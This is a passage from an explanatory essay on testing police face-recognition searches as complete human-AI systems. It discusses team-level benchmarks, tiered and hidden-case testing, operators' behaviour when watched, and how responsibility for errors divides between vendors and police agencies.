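The tester compares a person working with the AI to the person alone and to the AI alone, and can also measure how much an extra minute of human time improves the result. In a police search, a tester could measure what reviewers contribute by comparing their decisions with a rule that always accepts the software's first candidate. The tester could then check whether adding a second reviewer, or giving the first one five more minutes, removes enough false leads to justify the extra staff time.

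Few evaluations of this kind exist yet, and the Stanford researchers are still preparing theirs. *CentaurEval* (2025) applies the idea to programming, with problems that current AI cannot solve alone and that people solve too slowly without it. It selects tasks that require both the person and the AI, which is a good way to show what collaboration can achieve. A police evaluation must also include searches in which the operator makes the result worse.

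*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar change and lists other things to measure, including whether people rely on the AI to the right degree and how well the human-AI team recovers from mistakes. It cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which making the AI as accurate as possible on its own could make the team perform worse, because people found the AI's errors harder to predict.

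These proposals mostly measure how much the team achieves, but in a police search, errors harm people outside the team. A single score could improve because detectives find more culprits in less time, even as they send police to more innocent people. The tester should therefore report false leads separately.

### Is a whole-system test too expensive?

Testing people is slower and more expensive than running software on stored pictures, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would use cheap automated benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users for quick design trials, and real participants only when a system is close to deployment or when a new field needs a first measurement.

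For police searches, the tester could also reuse the staged videos. The National Physical Laboratory has run more than one company's live recognition software on the recordings it made in 2022. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory warns that such material has to stay secret, because developers with access may tune their software to the test. The tester could not reuse the reviewers' results, however, because new software will give the reviewers different candidates to judge.

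Simulated operators are less promising. Kulveit and colleagues concede that current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. In the British chatbot trial, simulated patients did far better than real ones. Software that imitates a sensible operator would also be unlikely to produce some of the bad inputs that real operators do, such as a photo of a suspect with a model's lips pasted on.

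A force could begin some of this work at little cost, without staging anything, by classifying a sample of its own searches and submitting a few hidden cases each month. Even without error rates, the sample would show whether sketches and edited images make up 0.1% or 10% of its searches.

### People who know they are being watched

An operator in an announced test may take more care than usual and avoid edits that would look bad in a report. Using each method's share of searches in real logs corrects part of this problem. If edited pictures make up 5% of ordinary searches but nobody edits a picture during the test, the tester can see that behaviour has changed and can estimate the error rate for edits from the cases with assigned methods.

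A tester can't tell from the logs whether reviewers were also more careful during the open test, but can find out by comparing its results with those from hidden cases that use the same kinds of pictures. Until somebody makes that comparison, the open test's result is best read as a lower estimate of the error rate.

### Results from one agency

A result from one police force may not apply to another, because forces use different galleries, thresholds, training and pictures. John Howard, formerly a senior scientist at the Maryland facility, warns in Biometric Update's *John Howard reflects on DHS biometrics evaluations and the AI testing landscape* that a system which rarely fails in one use can make an enormous number of mistakes in another.

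The formula makes this less of a problem by separating the mix of inputs from the errors. A second force with the same software, settings and review procedure could combine its own shares with the first force's error rates to get a rough estimate. It would have to remeasure *r* and *v* if its reviewers had less training, and *s* if its gallery were much larger. Several forces could also share one set of staged cases, which would show how much their results differ and reduce the cost for each.

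### Does testing a bad practice legitimise it?

A police force whose sketch searches had been part of an official evaluation might present them as approved. This risk is greatest if the tester publishes a single pass mark. In the first year of the invented example, sketches made up only 2% of searches, so the overall error rate of 0.94% would have hidden the fact that 16% of sketch searches put forward an innocent person. Publishing the error rate for each type of input would prevent this. Stating plainly that a test is not an endorsement also helps. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the plan for NIST's programme emphasises that it does not certify products.

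Police were using sketches in searches before any public evaluation of the practice, so refusing to test it would not have stopped them. NIST later found that such searches mostly fail, which is among the best arguments against them and shows that a test can support a ban as well as undermine one.

But an agency should not use the lack of a test as a reason to continue a practice. The case against searching with celebrities' photographs, for example, doesn't depend on test results. The tester could still include lookalikes in staged cases, where no real suspect is at risk, to find out how much harm past searches may have done. For disputed practices such as restoring a blurred face, the tester and the police could agree before the test on an error rate above which the police would stop the practice.

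### Who should answer for the errors?

One way to divide responsibility is to make vendors answer for the software and police agencies for how they use it, because a vendor can't know whether an officer will submit a sharp photograph or a sketch, and an officer can't inspect the neural network. The vendor would owe the agency an accurate benchmark result, and the agency would be responsible for everything after that.

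Dividing responsibility between vendor and agency works for simple cases. The vendor is at fault if the software fails on clear photographs that the vendor promised it could handle, and the agency should answer for an officer who ignores the instructions and pastes a stranger's eyes into a photograph.

Many errors, however, can't be assigned to the vendor or the agency alone. Vendors design the screen that operators see, and they may supply the editing tools, set the default threshold and decide whether a score appears as a percentage. Some have advertised searches using sketches. The reviewer's error rate also depends partly on the software. If the vendor tests only *s* and the agency tests only *r* on ordinary strangers, both can report good results even if the complete system performs badly.

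Only the agency can observe the whole search, so it should be responsible for measuring *E* before buying a system and while using it. The vendor should state which types of input the software is meant for, give error rates for each, and be accountable for any use it has advertised. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory also recommends checking that the version an agency buys is the one that was tested, since vendors update their algorithms often.

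Vendors have a commercial reason to publish their best figures, and a police force has reason to avoid learning that earlier arrests began with bad searches, so neither is a neutral judge of its own results. The laboratory argues that independent tests of complete systems should be a condition for selling biometric products for high-risk uses, a rule that would bring it work. Howard, who has since co-founded a testing company, also thinks there are too few independent testers and expects organisations to need them much as they need financial auditors. Their argument doesn't depend on these interests. An outside tester would still need the police force's logs, its operators' time and permission to submit hidden cases, and the force can refuse all of these unless a law or funding condition requires it to cooperate.
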